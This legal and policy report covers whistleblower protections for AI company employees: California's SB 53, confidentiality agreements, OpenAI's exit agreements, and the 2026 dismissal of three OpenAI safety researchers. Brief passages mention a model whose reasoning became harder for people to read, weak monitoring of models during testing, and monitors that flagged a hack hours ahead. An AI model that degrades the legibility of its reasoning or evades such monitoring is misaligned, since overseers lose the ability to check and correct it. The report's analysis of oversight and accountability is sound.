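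They also cite a survey of employees at frontier AI companies in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. The survey came from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded, and the respondents may be more worried than their colleagues. Even so, low confidence is a serious problem for a law that depends on employees choosing to report.

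### How the legislature narrowed the bill

SB 53 began in early 2025 as a bill on whistleblowers and public computing. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes a March version that let all employees report a "critical risk", including any cyberattack that could do enough harm. In July, Wiener added the disclosure duties that now make up most of the law. The table compares the whistleblower rules in the July version, as described in Bennett's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)* (2025), with those in the final law.

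| | July 2025 version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| People who could report a lawful danger | All employees and contractors | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Outside safety evaluators | Developers could not use contracts to stop them reporting | No protection |
| Minimum harm | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
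| Source of the harm | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | Attacks that a model conducts or assists | Attacks without meaningful human oversight |
| Lawful federal activity | Included | Excluded |

The legislature broadened the law by halving the number of deaths or injuries required, but its other changes narrowed it. The July version would have covered a model that helped a human hacker carry out a cyberattack, and its phrase "course of conduct" could have covered a series of linked attacks.

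Most of the cuts came between 2 and 5 September 2025, about a week before the final votes. Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, told the September hearing that the amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties. Wiener's staff acknowledged talks with TechNet, a technology trade group, and said Anthropic had given technical assistance. When the San Francisco Public Press asked who had requested the changes to the whistleblower rules, Wiener said he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name anyone.

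### Are the protections real?

Critics said the law appears to protect whistleblowers but actually protects companies from many of them, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The outlet reported that employees get protection only if a safety problem has already caused injury or death, or if they predict a catastrophe. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, said a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause.

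Employees can report before any harm occurs. Critics who say otherwise confuse the matters that employees can report with the definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly requires harm. A catastrophic risk is by definition something that has not happened yet, and a company can break its own framework without injuring anyone. Rosenberg also overstates the burden of proof, since an employee needs reasonable cause, not certainty. But the critics are right that SB 53 gives most employees no way to report a danger that breaks no law, and gives nobody a way to report a lawful danger below the threshold.

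The act protects reports about lawful but unsafe practices, and Wiener called it "a very bold new step" for that reason. This protection is new for AI companies in California, but New York already protected such reports in every industry, without setting a minimum death toll.

Defenders of the narrower rules make three main arguments. One is that people who work on safety can judge risks best, so limiting protection to them should produce better-informed reports. This is partly persuasive, since the state has few experts to sort good warnings from bad ones. However, the reasonable cause requirement already denies protection to poorly founded reports, without excluding an engineer outside the safety team who has strong evidence.

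Sunny Gandhi of Encode defended the limits as protecting trade secrets and keeping companies from being "dragged in public or in private". He argued that if too many people had these protections, more would use them unfairly. His argument would be stronger if the act protected leaks to the press, but it protects reports only to managers, certain colleagues and public authorities, and covered employees' reports to the state are exempt from public records requests. Letting more employees use these channels would add some risk of a leak, but much less than Gandhi's argument implies.

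The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups argued that the state did not need a special rule. In a joint letter quoted in the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), they said that existing law already covered AI safety and gave companies a clear line by protecting reports of illegal conduct. They also cited the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act as protecting reports of danger to the public, but its main whistleblower provision concerns fraud. Existing law covers many people but protects a much narrower range of reports, and the biological weapons tester would have had no clear protection under it.

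The groups' objection to vagueness was stronger. They warned that people in a research field can reasonably disagree about what counts as a "specific and substantial danger". Companies and employees both need to know what qualifies, and courts have not yet settled this. SB 53's high threshold was one way to limit such disputes, but it also excludes serious dangers that would be easy to recognise.

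### What the public can see

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to have an internal reporting channel, but not to publish its rules. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, more than a year before the act took effect. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) found that Google DeepMind had no public policy. Anthropic and xAI told the institute that they had policies but had not made them public, according to its *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Late that year, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that Anthropic was about to publish its policy, which would make it the second major AI company to do so.

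The AI Whistleblower Initiative campaigns for all AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, so that employees and the public can judge whether to trust the internal reporting systems. A published policy would show who runs the reporting channel, who may use it and how the company protects anonymity, which SB 53 does not specify. It would not show how the company handles reports in practice.

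The public also has little way of knowing how often employees use the new protections. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must produce a yearly report with anonymised totals, but it will include only reports from covered employees that his office has reviewed. It need not include breaches that other staff report under section 1102.5, or anything employees submit through a company's own channel. A low total could therefore mean that companies are behaving well, that they are resolving problems internally, or that employees are afraid to report.

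## Would these laws protect the researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026?

Around 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers denied this and said the dismissals would frighten other staff out of raising safety concerns. California's whistleblower laws probably do not protect anything the researchers shared with outside safety groups. The laws might protect warnings the three gave inside the company, but only if a warning described a breach of the law or a catastrophic danger and contributed to the dismissal.

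### The two accounts

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face hack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the evaluation organisation OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

The dispute seems to have begun with a leak. On 1 September the news site The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to read. OpenAI looked for the source, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal. In September its security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock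 their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research. The three had reportedly set messages in those chats to disappear. OpenAI already had reason to worry about security because the authorities had arrested one of its engineers weeks earlier for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

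OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three, including several violations of its rules on handling information. On 9 October it said it had dismissed them after a "thorough investigation", as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports. It added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It did not say what information was involved.

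The researchers had published their own account the day before, in a letter to three of OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source of the article on Astra. They argue that the article damaged their efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits to models that nobody can monitor. The table lists what each has said in the letter and elsewhere.

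| Researcher | Reason for the dismissal, according to the researcher | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, which OpenAI told him orally but not in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | Board members and senior executives knew of his work with other companies, and he removed sensitive details before sharing material |
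| Wang | Access to an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

Nobody disputes that Korbak dealt with METR as part of his job. The two sides disagree about whether the three researchers broke any rule, why OpenAI dismissed them, and whether confidential information left the company. The last question could be hard to settle because disappearing messages may leave neither side able to produce the full text, although Greenblatt could testify about what he received.

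### Official inquiries

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, was already pressing OpenAI about its security. On 10 August he had led dozens of members of Congress in writing to OpenAI and Anthropic, and he considered both companies' replies too guarded, according to his *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to OpenAI about the dismissals. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted a promise that it would not fire employees who share safety information, and a continued pause on its most capable models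 until independent oversight was in place. The letter set a deadline of 13 November, but it was not a subpoena, so OpenAI had no legal duty to answer.

News reports up to the end of October mention no lawsuit or retaliation complaint by the researchers. They could still complain to California's Labor Commissioner, because they have a year from the dismissal to do so. Attorney General Rob Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns the company's tests and its statements about them, not its treatment of the researchers.

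### The conversations with outsiders

Days after the dismissals, Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the Institute for Law & AI, wrote that the researchers might not legally count as whistleblowers, because California protects employees who disclose information to the government or inside their company, but not those who disclose it to private third parties or the press. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes his comment and reaches the same tentative conclusion. Bullock did not say the dismissals were justified, because he did not yet know what the researchers had shared or with whom.

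The lists of recipients in sections 1102.5 and 1107.1 support him, assuming the three researchers worked in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Their jobs probably made them covered employees under section 1107.1, but that would not protect disclosures to Greenblatt or METR, because neither is on either list.

Korbak could argue that METR was part of OpenAI's own investigation and that speaking to it was therefore an internal report. That is a reasonable description of METR's role, but the statutes refer to another employee with authority to investigate, and METR's staff were not OpenAI employees. He might have a better argument under Illinois's clause on an employer's contractors, if he told a supervisor at METR about a breach of the law or a specific danger and the supervisor told OpenAI. New York's statute has no such clause.

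The public may sympathise with Korbak and Balesni if they lost their jobs for talking to safety experts. But if a California court found that this was the only reason for the dismissals, it would probably rule for OpenAI, because employment in California is at-will. To win under the whistleblower statutes, the researchers would have to prove a different motive.

### Warnings inside the company

To be protected, the three researchers would need to identify a specific report they made to someone on the statutory list. According to the Free Press Journal, the Wall Street Journal described them as having campaigned inside OpenAI to keep the workings of AI systems visible and open to outside scrutiny. Balesni discussed monitoring commitments with board members and executives. Wang coined the term "pacing", and a petition signed by 394 OpenAI employees popularised it.

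Some of these concerns reached the right people, but their content may not qualify for protection. Asking AI companies not to build models whose reasoning nobody can read is a policy proposal, which section 1102.5 does not cover. A general warning that monitoring is getting harder probably doesn't describe the specific, catastrophic danger that section 1107.1 requires.

A more promising example is a warning that the members of Congress mention in their letter, citing the New York Times. Months before the Hugging Face hack, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. Constantin reports that when OpenAI later replayed the events, its new monitors flagged the hack more than 30 hours ahead, which suggests that the employees' concern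 was justified. Constantin does not identify the two employees, and they may not be among the three OpenAI dismissed.

An employee who gave such a warning could argue that OpenAI was misleading the public, because it had described its testing as robustly monitored. Bonta makes the same allegation in his lawsuit. The employee could also argue that weak monitoring breached the safety framework that SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow, if the framework promised stronger monitoring. In New York or Illinois, the employee could rely on the danger alone, without having to show a breach.

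### What each side would have to prove

If one of the three did make a protected report to a manager, that researcher would have to show that the people who decided on the dismissal knew of or suspected the report, and that it contributed to their decision. For a dismissal on 1 October, California's 90-day presumption of retaliation goes back to 3 July, so it covers reports made at any point in the Hugging Face investigation but not a warning given months before the hack.

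OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway. Its best evidence would be a written rule in force at the time and messages showing that the researcher broke it. Records showing that the investigation started with the article on Astra rather than the researchers' complaints would also help. If the researchers were passing on secret model designs, an earlier protected report would not save their jobs.

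Each researcher could challenge a different part of that defence. Korbak and his colleagues write that OpenAI was developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time", which would make it harder for OpenAI to show that he broke a clear rule. Balesni could call as witnesses the executives who knew about his outside work. Wang reported her own mistake, so she could ask how OpenAI had treated other employees who opened a message they should not have seen. She would still have to connect her dismissal to a protected report, since punishing a minor mistake too harshly is not in itself retaliation.

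An earlier dismissal at OpenAI shows how a company's motives can be mixed. In April 2024 it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. *OpenAI #8: The Right to Warn* recounts his claim that OpenAI told him he was fired rather than warned because of a separate memo about security. If he could prove that, and if the memo was a protected disclosure, the company would struggle to show that it would have fired him for the leak alone. Nobody has published a comparable statement by OpenAI in the 2026 case.

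Section 1102.5 also bans employers from punishing employees for reports they have not yet made, which could matter here. Bonta served his subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September, the day before the dismissals, and Korbak and Balesni knew a great deal about the incident he was investigating. Evidence that OpenAI wanted to keep them away from the state's investigators would make their case much stronger. No such evidence has emerged, and OpenAI's inquiry into the leak appears to have begun before the subpoena.

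The phone checks raise a separate question of labour law. Section 980 of the California Labor Code generally bars employers from asking to see employees' personal messages, but it makes an exception for messages the employer reasonably believes are relevant to an investigation of misconduct. OpenAI would rely on that exception. Even if the checks went beyond it, this would not prove that OpenAI dismissed the researchers for whistleblowing.

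### Should the law protect disclosures to evaluators?

Bullock thinks the law "probably shouldn't" protect disclosures to outside safety organisations. The main argument for his view is that details of a model's design can be very valuable to a competitor or a foreign government, and nobody can take them back once they have spread. The legislature would also have to define a safety organisation, since any group could call itself one. An employee can already take the same information to the Attorney General, whose office must protect the employee's confidentiality and, unlike a private group, can act on a breach of the law.

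The strongest reason to disagree is that evaluators now do some of the work people might expect of a regulator. Nolan reports that OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research six days of access after the hack, which critics considered too short. In September Anthropic said it would let outside evaluators check its safety practices. Korbak and colleagues note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly committed on 12 September to giving independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. But evaluators depend on staff to explain what they are looking at and what the company has left out. If employees can lose their jobs over how they talk to evaluators, they may disclose only what a lawyer has approved.

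Wang believes the dismissals have already sent this message to everyone still at OpenAI. The three also fear the company will use their case to justify ending or restricting its work with METR. So far the main evidence of a chilling effect is their own account of their former colleagues' fears, and they have an obvious interest in the dispute. The risk is still plausible, because OpenAI has not publicly explained what it does and doesn't allow.

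A narrower rule could meet most of the objections by protecting an employee who gives safety information to an evaluator the developer has engaged, as long as the information concerns the matter under evaluation and the evaluator has a duty to keep it secret. The developer already accepted some risk to its secrets when it engaged the evaluator. The auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 and the embedded evaluators in California's AB 1 would also be suitable recipients. Such a rule might have covered many of Korbak's conversations with METR, but probably not private Signal chats with an individual researcher, unless they were part of an agreed evaluation.

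Developers could reduce the problem without waiting for a new law. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear written rules would help employees avoid accidental violations and give the company better evidence against anyone who deliberately leaked its secrets.

### Jacob Coxon and the choice to resign

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and then warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). CBS News has also carried a video of an "Anthropic whistleblower", apparently Coxon, repeating a warning about AI in testimony.

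The whistleblower statutes would probably not have protected Coxon if Coxon had said the same thing publicly while still employed. California's list of people who can receive a protected report does not include the general public, and an opinion that a company is irresponsible does not identify a breach of the law. Resigning first removed the risk of dismissal. Employees who have a broad concern about AI but no specific violation to report therefore have a legal reason to leave before speaking. This is bad for safety, because former employees can no longer see new test results.

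Retaliation law offers little compensation for a voluntary resignation, because the employer has not dismissed anyone. The main exception is constructive dismissal, in which an employer makes working conditions so intolerable that a reasonable person would have to resign. The California Supreme Court set a strict standard for such claims in *Turner v. Anheuser-Busch* (1994). The employee had complained of illegal conduct by colleagues and later received a poor performance review, but the court did not consider this enough. Disagreeing with an employer's whole approach to AI would not be enough either.

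The law can still help people after they leave. California's rule covers disclosures made in an earlier job, and New York's statute forbids former employers from retaliating by harming a person's current or future employment. Neither rule makes a public warning a protected disclosure, and neither can force another AI company to hire someone it considers a risk.

Coxon and the three former OpenAI researchers can also give evidence to the state. Bonta could use what the three know about the Hugging Face investigation even if they have no retaliation claim. OpenAI can no longer threaten to dismiss them for giving evidence, but it may still be able to enforce confidentiality promises they made as employees.

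## Can confidentiality agreements and trade secret law keep employees silent?

California law bars companies from adopting policies that stop employees from reporting legal violations to the government. A company can still forbid employees to give confidential information to journalists or outside researchers, and it can often stop them from reporting a danger that breaks no law. Even an agreement that no court would enforce can keep employees quiet if they cannot afford to challenge it in court. The best-documented example in the AI industry is the exit agreements OpenAI used until 2024.

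### What employees sign

An employee who signs a nondisclosure agreement, or NDA, promises not to share the employer's confidential information. Employees usually sign one when they join, and the promise normally continues after they leave. A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise the company. It can cover opinions and facts that are already public, so a former employee could break it without revealing a secret.

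If someone breaks either promise, the company can sue for damages or ask a court to order the person to stop. American courts generally enforce contracts that people sign voluntarily, but they sometimes refuse when enforcement would harm an important public policy, such as letting people report crimes. An employee can't be sure what a court will decide, and may have to pay lawyers for years to find out. The Institute for Law & AI therefore considers an NDA a powerful deterrent even when a court might well reject it. It adds that companies can silence whistleblowers without meaning to, because a cautious company will define confidential information as broadly as it can.

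### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Piper wrote, in a passage quoted by Willison (2024), that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many, this was probably worth millions of dollars.

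The equity gave OpenAI much more power than an ordinary contract would have. A company that wants to punish a critic normally has to sue and prove its losses, but OpenAI could threaten to cancel the equity and leave the former employee to sue for its return. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, the company also threatened to make the equity unsellable. People who signed took on unlimited personal liability for financial or reputational harm they later caused OpenAI.

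Gantt recounts that former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo spoke out even though the company had initially made equity worth about $1.7 million conditional on his silence. Few people would take that risk. Someone in his position who saw only a 10% chance of losing the equity would still face an expected loss of $170,000, with nothing to gain personally by speaking.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He apologised for the provision, writing "i did not know this was happening and i should have", according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that Vox then obtained documents with equity provisions that Altman and other senior executives had signed. His signature makes his explanation less convincing,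 though it does not prove that he had read the clauses. Vox also found that employees had little time to decide and that threatening to take back vested equity was fairly uncommon in Silicon Valley, according to AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024).

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the provision dated from 2019, according to Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly*. *Non-Disparagement Canaries* dates the exit agreements to 2017 or earlier. Altman's assurance that OpenAI never took anyone's equity is a weak defence, because the threat could silence people as long as they believed it.

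After the reports, OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clauses from future contracts and released former employees from existing ones, except where the promise was mutual. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms, but it dropped them from its standard agreements and said it would not enforce existing ones against employees who raised safety concerns, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative.

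The *Right to Warn* open letter followed on 4 June 2024. Eleven of its thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024). Broad-Cavanagh, in *Governor Newsom Vetoes SB 1047, Rejecting AI Whistleblower Protections*, lists the four commitments they wanted from AI companies:

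- to stop using non-disparagement terms to discourage whistleblowing;
- to create an anonymous process for reporting safety concerns;
- to support a culture of open criticism;
- not to retaliate against employees who go outside the company after internal processes have failed.

OpenAI responded that it already had an anonymous hotline and supported government regulation, according to TechTarget's *Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws*. SB 53 later required large frontier developers to provide an anonymous channel. No California whistleblower statute goes as far as the fourth commitment, which would have covered warnings to the public.

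### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In June 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices financial markets. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone from impeding a person's contact with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can therefore act against a company over a contract the company has not yet used against anyone.

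The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*. They also alleged that employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that they had to give up federal whistleblower rewards. The SEC had punished similar terms before. In 2015 it penalised the engineering company KBR over a confidentiality statement, even though KBR had agreed to correct the wording. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, an energy company, $225,000 over its separation agreements. Monolith was privately held, like OpenAI, so the rule also applies to private companies.

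OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. Unsatisfied, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms and how many employees had requested permission to speak to federal authorities since 2023. The whistleblowers' lawyer said the SEC had responded to the complaint, but The Washington Post could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). No penalty against OpenAI appears to have followed.

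The SEC's rule would only partly protect AI safety staff, even if the agency enforced it vigorously, because it covers only reports about securities law.

### What developers allow now

The whistleblowing policy that OpenAI (2026) adopted in January 2026 is much more permissive than its old exit agreements. Staff may report concerns to any outside authority, including regulators, the police and Congress, without telling the company first. The policy lists "potentially catastrophic safety issues" among the matters that staff can report to the California Attorney General's hotline. It also covers contractors and interns, whom SB 53 leaves out.

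The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company has published. But it warns that internal policies do not usually create rights that an employee can enforce in court, particularly when the employment contract preserves the company's freedom to dismiss people. A contractor who lost work after warning the state might therefore have no legal claim, even if they could show that OpenAI had broken its policy.

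OpenAI still treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including the media, as misconduct, and it dismissed three researchers in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Removing documents from its computer systems is also misconduct unless the law protects it. In a statement published with the policy, OpenAI (2026) says that confidentiality agreements still bar current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in protected disclosures. The company cites the importance of its technology to US national security.

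Less is known about other developers. By January 2026 Anthropic had published a policy on reporting breaches of its own safety framework, but xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had still published nothing, according to AIWI. The Information reports that one company, which AIWI did not name, sent the group a cease-and-desist letter in response to its campaign for publication. Even a published policy does not show what employees have signed, and companies rarely release the contracts themselves.

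### Which agreements the law forbids

California's section 1102.5(a) forbids an employer to make, adopt or enforce "any rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents employees from making the disclosures the section protects. An employee can challenge such a rule without having lost a job over it. But the wording does not mention contracts. The Institute for Law & AI thinks similar wording in an early draft of SB 53 would probably not have covered an individual NDA that was not part of a broader company policy. A standard form that every new employee signs looks like a policy, but an agreement negotiated with one departing researcher may not.

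The final version of SB 53 closes this gap for covered employees. It bans contracts as well as policies that prevent them from reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 to the recipients the act lists. A frontier developer also may not make a contract that stops a covered employee from making a disclosure protected by section 1102.5. Other employees still depend on the older wording.

A separate California law, in force since 2022, bars employers from using exit agreements to stop departing employees from discussing unlawful acts in the workplace, no matter whom they tell. A lifelong ban on all criticism would be hard to reconcile with this law. But the legislature was mainly concerned with harassment and discrimination, and a court might not accept that releasing an unsafe model is an unlawful act "in the workplace".

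### Trade secret law and its exception for whistleblowers

A company can sue an employee who wrongfully discloses its trade secrets, even if the employee never signed a confidentiality agreement, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that the company makes reasonable efforts to protect. Model weights and unpublished training methods are obvious examples. A company might also claim that an unpublished safety test is a trade secret, especially if the result shows how the model works.

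Since 2016 the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given whistleblowers immunity from both, under state as well as federal trade secret law. The immunity has three conditions:

1. The person discloses the secret in confidence.
2. The recipient is a federal, state or local government official, or an attorney. The person may contact an official directly or through someone else.
3. The person's sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

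A person can also include a trade secret in court papers filed under seal. The violation need only be suspected, so an employee who turns out to be wrong can still be immune. The word "solely" creates a greater risk, because a company may argue that the employee also wanted to help a competitor or win a dispute with a manager. The list of recipients includes lawyers, so an employee can show the evidence to a lawyer and get advice before deciding whether to report. It does not include journalists or outside evaluators.

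The immunity does not prevent the company from suing. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. He claimed the immunity, but a federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case at the outset because he had not yet established the facts to support his defense.

The immunity also does not stop an employer from dismissing someone. Protection from dismissal has to come from a whistleblower statute, and section 1102.5 does not apply when an employer acts against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets. A company could therefore argue that it dismissed an employee for exposing a secret and not for reporting a crime. SB 53's section 1107.1 has no such exception.

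The largest gap concerns dangers that involve no violation of law. The table shows how the rules apply to different reports made in confidence to California's Attorney General.

| Report | Can a contract forbid it? | Does the trade secret immunity apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee reports a breach of the law | No | Yes |
| Another employee reports a breach of the law | No if the contract reflects company policy, otherwise unclear | Yes |
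| Covered employee reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law | No | No |
| Covered employee reports a smaller danger that breaks no law | Probably | No |
| Another employee reports any danger that breaks no law | Probably | No |

The third row applies to the San Francisco tester whose company lawfully released a model that helps users make a biological weapon. SB 53 protects the tester's job and prevents the company from using an NDA to block the warning. But the tester does not suspect a violation of law, so the federal immunity does not apply if the warning reveals a trade secret, such as an unpublished weakness in the model's safeguards. A court would probably be reluctant to punish a disclosure that state law expressly protects, but the question appears to be untested.

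The tester could leave the secret out, but officials might then find the warning harder to check. The tester would be safer looking for a possible breach of SB 53 in the same facts, such as a misleading summary of the test in the company's transparency report. If the tester reasonably suspected such a breach, both the whistleblower statutes and the federal immunity would cover the warning.

### Doe v. Google

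The leading example of employees using California labour law to challenge a technology company's secrecy began at Nest, a smart home device maker owned by Google. In April 2016 Google dismissed a product manager, known in court as John Doe, who had posted complaints about Nest's management on Facebook. *Google reaches $27 million settlement in case that sparked employee activism* (Albergotti, 2023) reports that Google accused him of breaking its data classification guidelines, which barred staff from revealing confidential information. Google reinstated him two months later, but that December he sued on the state's behalf under PAGA.

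Doe and two other workers challenged Google's confidentiality rules. According to the California Court of Appeal's *Doe v. Google, Inc* (2020), their main complaints were that the rules stopped employees from using their experience to compete with Google, reporting violations of the law, and speaking freely about their work. The workers argued that the rules would even forbid them to write a novel about Silicon Valley or to reassure their parents that they earned enough to pay their bills. Google pointed to a clause preserving employees' right to discuss working conditions with colleagues and report violations to the government. The workers replied that the clause was meaningless because Google threatened people for disclosing anything at all.

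The trial court dismissed these claims because it found that federal labour law, which protects employees who act together to improve their working conditions, displaced them. In September 2020 the Court of Appeal reversed the decision two to one, as JD Supra notes. The majority reasoned that the California statutes protect workers as individuals and set a minimum standard, which it called "an employee anti-gag rule". It also noted that federal labour law does not protect whistleblowing unrelated to working conditions, such as a report of securities fraud. The court allowed the case to continue but did not decide whether Google's rules were illegal.

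The workers then asked the trial court to rule, without a trial, that the written rules were unlawful on their face. They won only on their claim about competition. Google's standard agreement defined confidential information as anything relating to its business that was "not generally known". The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs’ Motion* (2022) held that this definition was so broad that it worked as a ban on joining a competitor, and such bans are void under California law.

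The judge rejected their request on whistleblowing, mainly because Google's agreement expressly allowed employees to communicate with government agencies. Part of the dispute concerned a training course called "You Said What?!", which told staff to avoid writing that Google had acted illegally or negligently. In one exercise, an employee drafted an email to his manager because he worried that an unsafe product was being rushed to market. The course advised him to delete a passage about lawsuits and personal negligence. The judge did not see this as a ban on whistleblowing, because the employee still sent the email and raised the concern.

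This reasoning is fair but incomplete, because following the advice could weaken a later retaliation claim. California mostly protects only reports of lawbreaking, so an employee who has removed every reference to illegality from an email will find it harder to prove that the email reported a violation.

Google settled for $27 million without admitting wrongdoing, and a judge approved the settlement in December 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Google Pays California, Workers Largest PAGA-Only Settlement* (2023) reports that the lawyers received $9 million. After other costs, 75% of the remaining $17.66 million went to the state and 25% to 96,939 employees, an average of about $46 each. The state's labour agency called the settlement the largest of its kind and said the case had led Google to change its policies. Google had revised its guidelines in 2017, soon after the suit began, but maintained that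 the guidelines had never unlawfully limited what employees could say.

The case shows that employees can challenge a secrecy policy, and get a very large company to change it, without proving that it silenced a particular whistleblower. Employees of a frontier developer could use the same approach if their NDAs covered everything they learned at work. But the suit took seven years, and $27 million was less than an hour's revenue for Google's parent company, Alphabet. The settlement also left the whistleblowing claims undecided. The 2022 order shows that a clear exception for reports to the government will help developers defend even a very broad NDA, provided they do not punish people who use the exception.

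### The case for keeping secrets

Some confidentiality also protects the public. The Institute for Law & AI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company acquire a rival's model weights or research secrets by hiring someone with access to them. Developers would then have less reason to pay for research, including safety research. Publicly disclosing a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it. If someone leaked a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power could run the model and remove its safeguards.

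These are good reasons to limit who may receive a secret, but much weaker reasons to stop an employee from warning the government in confidence, since an employee can usually report a danger without handing over model weights. These reasons also do not justify non-disparagement agreements, because an NDA can protect secrets without forbidding criticism based on public facts.

Sending secrets to the government carries some risk too. A convincing warning about biological weapons might have to include the prompts that defeated a model's safeguards, and a general whistleblower hotline is a poor place to send them. The Institute for Law & AI recommends a designated government office for such reports, experienced in handling sensitive information about AI security. It also recommends a rule, similar to one in federal securities law, that no agreement can waive whistleblower protections.

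Congress could also extend the trade secret immunity to confidential reports of a substantial and specific danger, even when the employee does not suspect a violation of law. If the immunity applied only to reports to the designated office, companies could still sue employees who leaked secrets to competitors or the press.

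## What can a dismissed employee recover, and does it deter the company?

In California, an employee dismissed for a protected disclosure can complain to the state's Labor Commissioner or sue. A complaint costs nothing to file but has often taken years and produced little. A lawsuit can win millions of dollars, unless the employee has signed an agreement to settle disputes in private arbitration. The civil penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, so a frontier developer has more to fear from a lawsuit and bad publicity.

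### Complaining to the Labor Commissioner

The Labor Commissioner runs the state office that enforces employment law. A complaint goes through four stages, according to the California Labor Commissioner's Office's *Retaliation and Discrimination Complaints*:

1. The employee files a complaint, normally within a year of the dismissal.
2. Staff check that the office has jurisdiction and decide whether to investigate.
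3. A neutral investigator interviews both sides and any witnesses. The investigator can subpoena evidence and may suggest a settlement.
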